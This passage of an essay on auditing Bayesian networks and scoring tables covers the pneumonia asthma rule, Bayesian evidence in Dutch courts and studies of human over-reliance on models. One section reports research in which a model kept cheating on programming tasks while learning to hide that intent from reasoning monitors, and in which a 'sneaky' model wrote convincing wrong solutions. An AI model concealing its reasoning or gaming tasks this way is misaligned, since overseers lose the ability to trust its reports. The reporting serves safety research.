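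An expert can repair such a model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. If the term is deleted, the model scores asthmatics as average patients, although the doctors believed that their risk without hospital care was much higher. Redrawing it is closer to the truth, but the records contain few untreated asthmatics, so the expert has to replace a precise but misleading value with an estimate.

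Whether the asthma term is an error depends on what the model is for, so an expert has to know the purpose before starting the audit. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) describes the original model as correct for a health insurer, who wants to predict what will happen to patients under current care, but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. He adds heart disease and an obstructed airway to the conditions that appeared to lower the risk. He also warns about jumps at round numbers, which almost always come from human decisions or policies rather than biology.

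Nobody knows how many faults the doctors missed, because nobody had a complete list of them. The team objected to the neural networks for the same reason. They knew several ways to correct the networks for asthma, but could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also get prompt care, and a network could then have learned that they are at low risk.

### Bayesian analyses in Dutch courts

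Dutch courts have examined several attempts to calculate the probability of guilt from all the main evidence in a case. In the "Breda Six" case, about the killing of a woman in 1993, the prosecution submitted a report by the physicist Frans Alkemade, who put the probability that at least one of the six suspects was involved at 99.7%. He estimated a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and multiplied the ratios together. On the log-odds scale, his method is a scoring table without context rows.

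A second expert, appointed to assess the report, objected that Alkemade had not justified treating the evidence as independent. In October 2015 the Court of Appeal in The Hague set aside Alkemade's conclusions, though it found all six guilty on other grounds. The blog post *Update on the use of Bayes in the Netherlands Appeal Court* (2015) argued that the case was "crying out" for a Bayesian network, which can represent dependence between pieces of evidence.

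The same two experts also disagreed about a series of fires in the small town of Oosterland. Alkemade estimated that fifteen unrelated fires in six months had a probability of at most one in a million, and concluded that the fires must have been related. The reviewer identified this as the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. The conclusion could still be right, but supporting it also requires the probability of the fires if they were related and the prior probability that they were related.

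Even a specialist who checks a calculation line by line can wrongly report an error. In the Breda case, the reviewer claimed that one of Alkemade's probabilities did not follow from the others, and later had to concede that it did.

Judges were better at auditing the choice of evidence than the calculation. Mackor (2025), in *Bayesian Modelling of Criminal Cases as a Whole*, reviewed the published rulings up to October 2025. In one 2016 case, the district court rejected an analysis for the defence partly because it would have selected and assessed the evidence differently. This objection was legitimate, and checking the arithmetic would not have revealed it. In the 2018 appeal, the court also claimed that the Bayesian method assumes all evidence to be independent. As Mackor points out, this is true only of the simplified version that multiplies separate ratios, so the court attributed a real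 weakness of one kind of model to the whole theory.

Mackor instead suggests that judges could first reach a provisional view in the usual way, then compare it with their own Bayesian analysis. If the two differ, they could look for the reason, which might be an error in either one.

### Two networks of one robbery

In 2025, Hampson and van Leeuwen tried this kind of double-check in *Investigating the value of qualitative Bayesian networks of complete cases*. They modelled a case in which an appeal court had convicted a defendant of the armed robbery of a supermarket, based on many pieces of evidence that were each weak on their own. Hampson works in a law faculty and van Leeuwen in an institute for mathematics and computer science, and both had built Bayesian networks before. Each read the verdict and built a model of it without seeing the other's work.

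| | Modeller 1 | Modeller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variables in the finished network | 24 | 52 |
| Arrows | 25 | 56 |
| Pieces of evidence | 12 | 26 |
| Time, including reading the verdict | 3.1 hours | 9.5 hours |

The experts worked from the same text, so their networks differ because of how they divided up the story and which construction method they followed. A difference between the audited network and another expert's is therefore not by itself evidence of a mistake.

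Both modellers drew the arrows first and added the probabilities later. The arrows alone helped them find implicit assumptions and incomplete dependencies in the court's reasoning, but exposed no probabilistic fallacies. Adding the probabilities then forced them to revise their graphs. Modeller 2 replaced or reworded 18 of the 52 variables, and both modellers changed how they represented the gun. An expert who reviews a graph before anyone has added the probabilities may therefore approve a structure that will have to change.

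The pair then built a joint network with 51 variables and agreed on its probabilities. In August 2026, van Leeuwen and Hampson, in *Casing the Joint*, reported an audit of its outputs. They calculated the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence for guilt and compared it with what they had expected. Five of the 17 entries on their list were out of line:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Why it was unexpected |
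|---|---|---|
| Gun similar to the robber's (six variables combined) | 1 | A possible match, and witnesses who disagreed with it about the colour, should have some effect |
| Witness who saw a tattoo on the robber's neck | 0.96 | The defendant has no tattoo, so this testimony, if true, would clear him |
| Witness who saw no tattoo | 1 | Should have some effect |
| Video showing no tattoo | 1 | Should have some effect |
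| Witness who recognised her former partner | 141 | She recognised him only after learning who the defendant was |

None of these faults was apparent in the tables, where each number had seemed reasonable to the people who chose it. This is a good reason to show experts the strength of each piece of evidence, as a scoring table does. It also qualifies Pitchforth and Mengersen's warning about people who review their own work. Van Leeuwen and Hampson did object to their own network, probably because they were judging consequences they had never seen rather than the numbers they had just entered.

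They next added the evidence in the order it emerged and tracked the probability of guilt. It started at 0.01%, based on a rough estimate of how many men in the area owned guns, and rose to 32% with the evidence about the robber's gait. The rest of the prosecution's evidence raised it to 94%, and the defence's evidence lowered it to 78%. Then the former partner's testimony, the least trusted item on the list, raised it to 99.8%.

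This second check also showed an interaction that the list of ratios did not. The make of the car raised the probability of guilt from 73% to 87%. The car's specific features and a witness's description of it had ratios of 12 and 14, but together they raised the probability only to 89%, because all three items are evidence of the same fact. Someone who treated the last two as independent and multiplied their ratios would get 99.9%, which is the double-counting error that an auditor with a scoring table can make.

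Finally, they calculated the probability of guilt for all 65,536 combinations of 16 pieces of evidence. The probability was always close to zero when fewer than six pieces favoured the prosecution, and always above 80% when 14 or more did. The network as a whole thus behaves sensibly, and an expert who saw only this result might have approved it despite its faults with the tattoo and the former partner.

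### Disagreement, deference and prior belief

All of these audits depend on someone finding a result surprising, so errors that match people's expectations are hard to catch. The asthma rule attracted attention because it contradicted common sense. If the records had exaggerated the danger of cancer to pneumonia patients, the cancer term would have raised the predicted risk, as expected, and probably nobody would have questioned it.

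The robbery audit has the same limitation. Van Leeuwen and Hampson accepted a likelihood ratio of 90 for the gait evidence because it matched their expectations, although it moved the probability of guilt further than anything else the prosecution offered before the final witness. A specialist in gait analysis would have to judge whether a similar way of walking deserves a ratio of 90 or 9. Revising a network until every output agrees with the modellers' intuition is also risky, because they can then no longer use the network to correct that intuition. Van Leeuwen and Hampson recognise this risk and treat each mismatch as a possible error in either the network or their own judgement.

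Clinicians may have the opposite problem and agree too readily. *A mixed-methods investigation of clinician attitudes towards explainable AI* (Orłowska, 2024) surveyed ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia about a system that recommended whether to admit or discharge COVID-19 patients. They accepted its recommendation 86% of the time, but only 50% of the classifications they saw were correct. If both figures cover the same responses, they accepted at least 72% of the wrong recommendations, even if they accepted every correct one.

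With only ten participants, the exact rate means little, and clinicians who complied were not necessarily deferring to the model, since they might have made the same mistake unaided. Still, the result is a serious reason to worry about audits in which experts see the model's answer first. It is safer for experts to write down their own probability, or how much they think each finding should count, before they see the model's.

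The clinicians found the Bayesian network the least helpful of the three explanations they saw and said it took too much effort. They preferred SHAP's sum of contributions. Their preference is some support for giving experts a scoring table instead of a graph, but it isn't evidence that they would find more errors with the table. Renooij's slides quote a user of a real application who wanted a 95% confidence interval with each prediction. Intervals could help an auditor too, because a wide one would show that a result depends on numbers nobody knows well.

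### Networks drafted or described by language models

Language models can now propose a network's variables, arrows and probabilities from a short description of the problem, and turn a finished network's results into prose. Both uses change what the expert has to check.

A reviewer can ask physicians where their numbers came from. A language model will also give a reason if asked, but the reason may just be a plausible one made up afterwards. The expert should therefore ask for a source for each influential number, read the source, and treat any number without one as a guess. Sensitivity analysis can show which numbers are influential. The robbery network shows the risk of relying on individually plausible guesses, since its probabilities also had no data behind them and their combined effect surprised the people who had agreed on them.

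Asking a language model to review its own draft repeats the mistake of asking experts to approve their own network. Reproducing the chest-clinic network is also a poor test of a language model's ability, because the model may have memorised such a common example.

If a language model only describes the results, the expert has to check each sentence against a number. One error to look for is a reversed conditional probability. An abnormal X-ray is 16 times as likely in a patient with lung cancer as in one without. A careless paraphrase would be that a patient with an abnormal X-ray is 16 times as likely to have cancer as not, which would mean a probability of 94% instead of the correct 48.9%.

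Words for the strength of evidence can also confuse experts, because there is no common scale. In Sevilla and colleagues' factor arguments, evidence that multiplies the odds by 5 counts as "strongly" raising a probability. On the Netherlands Forensic Institute's scale, as Mackor reports it, the same evidence is "slightly more likely" under one hypothesis than the other, a phrase that covers ratios from 2 to 10. A language model trained on both kinds of text could use either term. Printing the ratio next to the term would solve this.

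The prose may also contain a causal link that is not in the network, such as a remark that travellers to Asia often smoke. The expert should be able to check every "because" against the network's arrows and strike out any that has no matching arrow.

### From orderly networks to other systems

Sevilla studied Bayesian networks to help make AI systems more transparent, but he doubted whether the work would help. In a Bayesian network, people have already given each variable a meaning, so researchers only need to explain how the network combines the variables. In other systems, they must first find out which concepts the system uses and where. He worried that lessons from Bayesian networks might not carry over to "messier architectures", and that it might be a mistake to study how to explain clean models before learning how to find the concepts in other systems.

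One reader replied in the comments that future AI need not be messier, because there was "at least a fighting chance" that a core component of an artificial general intelligence would be a Bayesian network or something close to one. The reader based this partly on findings in neuroscience. Even if this is right, it only partly resolves the doubt. The doctors could explain the asthma rule because it contained the word "asthma", but a network that a machine had learned for itself might have millions of unnamed variables.

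The pneumonia project is better evidence that auditing one model can reveal faults in another. The team found the asthma problem in the readable rules, without looking inside the neural networks, and inferred that more powerful models trained on the same records must have learned it too. An expert can therefore use a readable model to find faults that a less readable one has also learned from the data, but not mistakes that only the less readable model makes.

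## Where the three aims conflict and where they do not

Accuracy and simulability conflict wherever findings interact, because each context row added to a scoring table brings it closer to the full inference but gives the user another condition to check. Simulability does not always help scrutability, since people who can follow a model by hand are sometimes worse at correcting its mistakes. Inaccuracy can also make scrutiny less reliable, because an expert who objects to an inaccurate table may have found a fault that isn't in the network.

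### Why accurate tables grow

A table can match the full inference exactly if it has a row for every combination of findings that someone might enter. In the chest clinic, each of the seven variables other than lung cancer can be yes, no or unknown, which allows up to 2,187 combinations. A network with 16 observable findings allows at least 43 million.

The procedure in Sevilla's *Trying to approximate Statistical Models as Scoring Tables* (2021) needs far fewer rows because it follows the paths in the graph, but the number of rows also multiplies as a path gains colliders. The path from the visit to Asia produces 12 rows. If a path like this had a second collider that six different observations could open, it would produce up to 72 rows, and a third such collider would raise the maximum to 432.

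Some networks have no short table, even though inference in them is fast. Suppose ten switches control one lamp, and flipping any of them turns the lamp on or off, as on a staircase. If we know the positions of nine switches, the probability that the lamp is on is still 50%, so a row that mentions nine or fewer switches can't carry any points. The table needs a separate row for each of the 1,024 settings of the ten switches. Inference is still fast because a computer only has to track whether the number of raised switches is odd or even. Diseases rarely behave this way.

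### Networks that are hard for computers too

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is too. Nobody has found a method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

Each of these puzzles gives a list of statements and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether the statements can be made true or false in a way that meets every condition. We can turn the puzzle into a Bayesian network by representing each statement as a fair coin and each condition as a variable with three coins as parents. A further chain of variables computes whether all the conditions hold. With *n* statements, the probability that all the conditions hold is the number of solutions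 divided by 2ⁿ. A program that could always calculate this probability quickly could therefore also determine quickly whether the puzzle has a solution.

The problem remains hard even if we allow errors. Suppose a program only guarantees that its answers are less than 50 percentage points from the exact probability. We enter as evidence that all the conditions hold, and ask for the probability that the first statement is true. The program must give more than 50% if the statement is true in every solution, because the exact answer is then 100%, and less than 50% if it is false in every solution. If there are solutions of both kinds, either choice is safe. We therefore set the statement to true if the program gives more than 50% and to false otherwise, enter that as evidence, and go on to the next statement. After *n* questions, we have a solution if there is one.

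Adding up a short scoring table is quick, so a program that could quickly turn any network into a short table with errors always below 50 points would let us solve these puzzles quickly. Unlimited time to prepare the table would not help either. For puzzles of a given size, we could build one network with a variable for every possible three-part condition, then enter as evidence only the conditions of the puzzle we want to solve. A short table for each coin in this network would let us solve every puzzle of that size quickly, which most computer scientists also consider impossible.

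These results rule out a method that works for every network, but a particular network can be much easier. Treewidth measures how tangled a network is. For a network of yes-or-no variables with treewidth *w*, variable elimination in the best order needs tables of at most 2^(w+1) entries. That limit is 8 entries for the chest-clinic network, which has a treewidth of 2, and about two million for a network with a treewidth of 20. Sevilla and colleagues found that the time to compute factor arguments also rose with treewidth. They tested networks with a treewidth of up to 4 and recommend about 2.

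Another reason for optimism is that only a few variables usually matter for a given question. *Most Frugal Explanations in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2014) starts from this observation and studies the search for the most probable combination of diagnoses, which is also NP-hard, even to approximate. In an example from ALARM, the anaesthesia network, two pressure readings are high and the other findings are normal. The most probable explanation is loss of blood volume with no other problem, at 58%, followed by no problem at all, at 11%. The patient's arterial carbon dioxide does not change which explanation is most probable, although the graph does not rule out an influence.

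A table for choosing the diagnosis in that situation could omit carbon dioxide. But identifying which variables can safely be omitted may require an intractable calculation, and a variable that never matters in ordinary cases may matter in a rare one. Kwisthout proposes summing over the variables that seem relevant and trying a few sampled values for the rest. A designer who shortens a scoring table similarly risks omitting a variable that matters in rare cases, and should test those cases separately.

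### Rudin's case for simple models

Cynthia Rudin, who helped develop the scoring system SLIM, argues that a simple model can be as accurate as a complex one, contrary to common belief. One of her examples is a list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences, which predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), she also argues that any explanation of a complex model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always agreed with the model could replace it. She therefore recommends building a model that people can read in the first place.

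Her more general argument concerns sets of equally good models. For a class of models *F*, such as all scoring tables with up to ten rows, the Rashomon set contains every model that does almost as well as the best one, *f*\*:

$$\{f\in F:\ \text{loss}(f)\le\text{loss}(f^*)+\varepsilon\}$$

Here the loss measures prediction errors on data, and *ε* is the extra error we accept. The name comes from the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. If the data are noisy, many different models fit them about equally well. The larger and more varied this set of models is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. Semenova, Rudin and Parr found that when the set made up a large share of the possible models, different learning methods tended to perform similarly.

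The results for medical models largely support Rudin, since the readable pneumonia model and Georgantas and Richiardi's hand-calculated scores predicted about as well as far more complex models. FasterRisk's two tables for breast lesions are an example of equally good models. However, *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) notes that a model simple enough to understand sometimes predicts less well.

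All of this concerns predictive accuracy. *Interpretable machine learning* distinguishes it from descriptive accuracy, which is how well an interpretation captures what a model has learned. Accuracy in Sevilla's sense is closer to descriptive accuracy, because the standard of comparison is a particular network.

Two models can be almost equally accurate and still disagree on many cases, as the chest clinic example shows. Suppose real patients follow the network exactly, and the clinic predicts cancer when the probability is at least 50%, using only the X-ray and the tuberculosis test. The table with one row per finding never gives a probability above 48.9%, so it predicts "no cancer" for everyone and is right for 94.5% of patients. The full inference is right for 95.2%, but its answer differs from the table's for 10% of patients. In general, two models that are each right 90% of the time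 can disagree in as many as 20% of cases.

Rudin's argument therefore gives a hospital with good records a strong reason to fit a short table directly to the data instead of using the network. It doesn't help someone who has to audit a network that already exists, or a network that experts built because they had no data. For the robbery network from the Dutch courts, for instance, there is no set of similar cases with known outcomes from which to learn a simpler model.

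Choosing between equally good models can also hide a problem. If doctors in the pneumonia project could have chosen an equally accurate table without the asthma row, they might have preferred it because it looked more sensible. They would then have had no reason to ask why asthmatic patients in the records died less often.

### Simulating a model and correcting its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people who can work out a model's answer also notice when the answer is wrong. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online in the United States, who estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a model.

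The model estimated an apartment's price by adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracting $260,000. A second version also used six other facts, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw how the model calculated the price, and others saw only the result. The first experiment had four such groups of about 250 people each, and a fifth group of 252 who had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two versions gave the same price, rounded to the nearest $100,000, for all but one of the apartments. Nearly all the differences between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

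Participants first practised on ten apartments and learned their true prices. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The first ten of these new apartments were ordinary. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, so the model overvalued them. The twelfth, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the model priced it at about $1.5 million.

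People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions (p < 0.001), while those who saw all the workings of the eight-fact model were the worst. So showing the workings made the model easier to simulate only when there was little to calculate.

This did not lead to better use of the model. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the simple, transparent version followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the complex version as a black box (p = 0.5). Participants with a model did better than those without one, but they would have done better still by accepting its predictions unchanged.

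For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the model's workings stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who did not. The later experiments varied the conditions to find out why.

| Experiment | People | Main change | Effect of seeing the workings on estimates for the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Closer to the inflated price (p = 0.003) |
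| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high, nearer the US average | Closer to the inflated price (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 999 | Own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference (p = 0.85) |
| 4, no warning | 397 | No guessing of the model's prediction | Closer to the inflated price (p < 0.001) |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message that the apartment is unusual | No significant difference (p = 0.996) |

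The effect is consistent but small. Judging by the test statistics, seeing the model's workings accounts for about 1% of the variation in estimates in the first experiment and 3% in the second. The results for the eleventh apartment, which has one bedroom and two bathrooms, are less clear. In the first experiment, the groups' estimates did not differ significantly in their distance from the model's prediction, yet people who saw the workings made much worse estimates of the true price. These two results are hard to reconcile, because an estimate between the true price and the prediction gets closer to one as it moves away from the other.

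Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the cause is information overload, with people too busy with the model's numbers to notice that the apartment is odd. They also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. In the first two experiments, people who understood the model had just guessed the high price it would predict, which could have pulled their own estimates up. But the effect remained in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing, so this kind of anchoring can't be the whole explanation.

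In the fourth experiment, a warning to look at the unusual feature removed the difference for the three-bathroom apartment, which supports the overload account. A smaller gap in the same direction may have remained for an even odder apartment of only 350 square feet (p = 0.10). But if too much information were the problem, eight visible numbers should do much more harm than two, and the researchers found no strong effect of the number of facts on how well people corrected the mistakes. Perhaps people who see a sensible calculation feel less need to question the result.

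An easy precaution may be to have people write down their own estimates before they see the model. In the third experiment, people who did this corrected the model's mistakes equally well with and without seeing its workings. But that experiment also changed the training and the order of the tasks, so we can't be certain the early estimates made the difference.

These results suggest that clinicians given a scoring table may not reliably catch its errors during routine work. An audit is a different task, because participants had to correct a price and were not asked what was wrong with the model. The researchers chose the unusual apartments by reading the model's numbers and seeing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, which they say would have been harder with a black box. Transparency helped them examine the model, although it distracted participants who were dealing with individual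 apartments.

### Later tests with other tasks

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested whether these findings extend to a related task. They showed 796 people explanations of two models for predicting Airbnb prices and asked which would be more accurate in use. One model was trained on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles. The test used New York listings, so the New York model was the right choice. Each explanation was a bar chart of the most important inputs. A control group saw bars of random length.

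People chose correctly 61.6% of the time with SHAP and 50.9% with ridge regression, a simple linear model. With the random bars they were right 54.8% of the time, perhaps because some chose the model with the lower displayed error. After adjusting for other differences, Dinu and colleagues found that ridge regression worked best with one set of inputs and worst with another. The number of inputs on the chart had no detectable effect. These results suggest that a simple model is not always more useful. However, the researchers did not test whether people could simulate a model or correct a large mistake, so the study does not settle whether the overload account is right.

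Two studies of people using forecasts give mixed results. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), participants who saw the model's workings made slightly smaller errors on average than those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The average could also hide worse performance on a few unusual cases. In *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), people who saw how the model worked adjusted its forecasts less, which helps when the model is right but leaves more of its errors uncorrected. The people who received no explanation reported the best understanding of the model, which is another reason to distrust self-reported understanding.

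People can also read too much into a model that is easy to understand. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) compared explanations of decision trees and logistic regression. Participants understood the stated information equally well for both, but with decision trees they were worse at recognising what the explanation had left unspecified. Similarly, a physician who sees no row for travel in a short scoring table may conclude that travel never matters, although the designer may have dropped the row to save space.

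### When the table has faults of its own

A row in a scoring table can look wrong because the network is wrong or because the conversion went wrong, and an expert reading the table may not be able to tell which. In the chest clinic example, an abnormal X-ray gets +0.66 if someone mistypes the X-ray's false-alarm rate as 0.50 and a program converts the network exactly. It gets +0.64 if the network is correct and the program uses delta propagation. A physician who expects a much larger number would object to both. If each point stands for 0.7 in log-odds, both errors give the row one point instead of four.

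appliedAI's *interpretability tradeoff*, a set of seminar slides, describes the general problem: someone who explains a black box with a simpler model now has two models to trust. The slides add that such a substitute is never completely accurate. That is usually true, but Shih and colleagues' decision diagrams are an exception, because they match every decision of the original network.

An inaccurate table can waste much of an expert's effort. If one row is wrong because of the network and three are wrong because of the conversion, even an expert who flags exactly those four rows will find only one fault in the network. The model's builders may stop taking the expert's objections seriously after several turn out to be about conversion errors.

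A conversion error can also hide an error in the network. If the correct value of a row is +1.5, the network's error might lower it by 1 and the conversion error might raise it by 1. The row then shows +1.5, as the expert expects. The expert approves it, but the software that runs the network continues to give wrong answers.

A program can usually determine whether an error comes from the network or from its conversion into a simplified version. When a physician objects to the row for an abnormal X-ray, the program enters that finding alone and runs the full inference. If the probability of cancer matches the row's 10.1%, the error is in the network, but if it is 48.9%, the conversion introduced it. A careful designer would run this check for every row in advance and print the exact value. The check is impractical only for networks where exact inference is too slow, which are also the networks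 experts most need simplified.

Improving accuracy usually helps scrutability by removing false leads, but accuracy alone isn't enough. Lakkaraju and Bastani showed that accurate explanations can still mislead.

### Language models that show their working

Developers face a similar conflict when they train a language model to give reasoning that people can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI found that rewarding a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems made its solutions harder for people to check. They then trained a smaller model to classify solutions as correct or incorrect, and rewarded the larger model for correct solutions that the smaller one classified as correct. They also trained a "sneaky" version of the larger model to write wrong solutions that looked right, and used these to train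 the smaller model to detect them.

People with limited time became better at judging the helpful model's solutions. But that model solved fewer problems than one trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. The experiment used one kind of problem and models from 2024, so the loss may be much larger or smaller for current systems.

An obvious remedy is to have one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution so that people can follow it. This preserves the answer's accuracy, but the rewritten reasoning may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer. A scoring table made from a Bayesian network has the same weakness.

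Rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks can also train it to hide misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model continued to cheat but stopped writing that it intended to. Anyone who checked only the reasoning would have thought the cheating had stopped.

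Readers may also accept reasoning because it is detailed. In *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024), people judged a system that turns plain-English questions into database queries. Those given the least detailed explanations were more cautious about accepting the system's answers, while those given the most detailed ones complained that the explanations were long and complicated. One participant given medium detail wrote that the AI was "often wrong but still convincing, which is concerning".

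### Three versions of the chest-clinic model

The conflicts are easiest to compare in the chest clinic example, where each point is worth 0.7 in log-odds. The patient in the table below is a smoker with an abnormal X-ray, shortness of breath and confirmed tuberculosis.

| | One row per finding | With context rows | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error over the four X-ray and tuberculosis results | 13.3 points | 2.4 points | 0 |
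| The patient's probability of lung cancer | 80.2% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| Work by hand | 3 additions | 5 additions, after checking 8 paths | 240 operations to cover every combination of travel, smoking, X-ray and breathing |
| False-alarm rate of 0.50, not 0.05 | Abnormal X-ray falls from 4 points to 1 | The same, and the context rows shrink | Visible in the X-ray's probability table |
| Tuberculosis rate after a visit to Asia of 0.50, not 0.05 | No change in points | Visit to Asia with an abnormal X-ray goes from −1 point to −3 | Visible in the tuberculosis table |

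Adding the context rows corrects the patient's result and reveals the wrong tuberculosis rate, which the shorter table does not show at all. However, the user has to choose the right rows, which is much harder than doing the two extra additions.

The full network is exact, and both errors are visible in its tables, but nobody would work through the calculation at a bedside. The network also doesn't show the expert how much each finding counts towards cancer. The last two rows of the comparison describe only what physicians could see. Nobody has measured how many would notice the errors.

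The short table hides an error, which is dangerous if experts approve the table and the clinic then runs the full network. For a visitor to Asia with an abnormal X-ray, the correct probability of cancer is 37.1%. With the wrong tuberculosis rate, the full network gives 10.0%, while the short table made from it still gives 47.2%. If the clinic used only the short table, this error would hardly affect its patients.

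### Choosing a version by the purpose of the audit

Simulability matters least when experts are deciding whether to approve a network that a computer will run. They should get the original probability tables and a scoring table whose rows, including the rare ones, come from the full inference. Software can select the rows for each test patient, so the experts can spend their time judging whether the numbers make sense.

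If staff will use the table without a computer, it has to be short, and the experts should audit the table itself. The designer should test it on people like those who will use it, and state when not to use it. If good patient records exist, it is probably better to follow Rudin's approach, which is to learn the table from the records and judge it by its predictive accuracy. Experts would still have to look for patterns like the one for asthma.

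When a reviewer needs to check a single decision, such as a biopsy that a patient questions, a program can print only the rows that apply, along with the findings it left out and why it omitted each one. The reviewer can repeat the addition and compare the total with the result of the full inference. If the two lead to different decisions, the reviewer should not accept the table as an explanation of what the network did.
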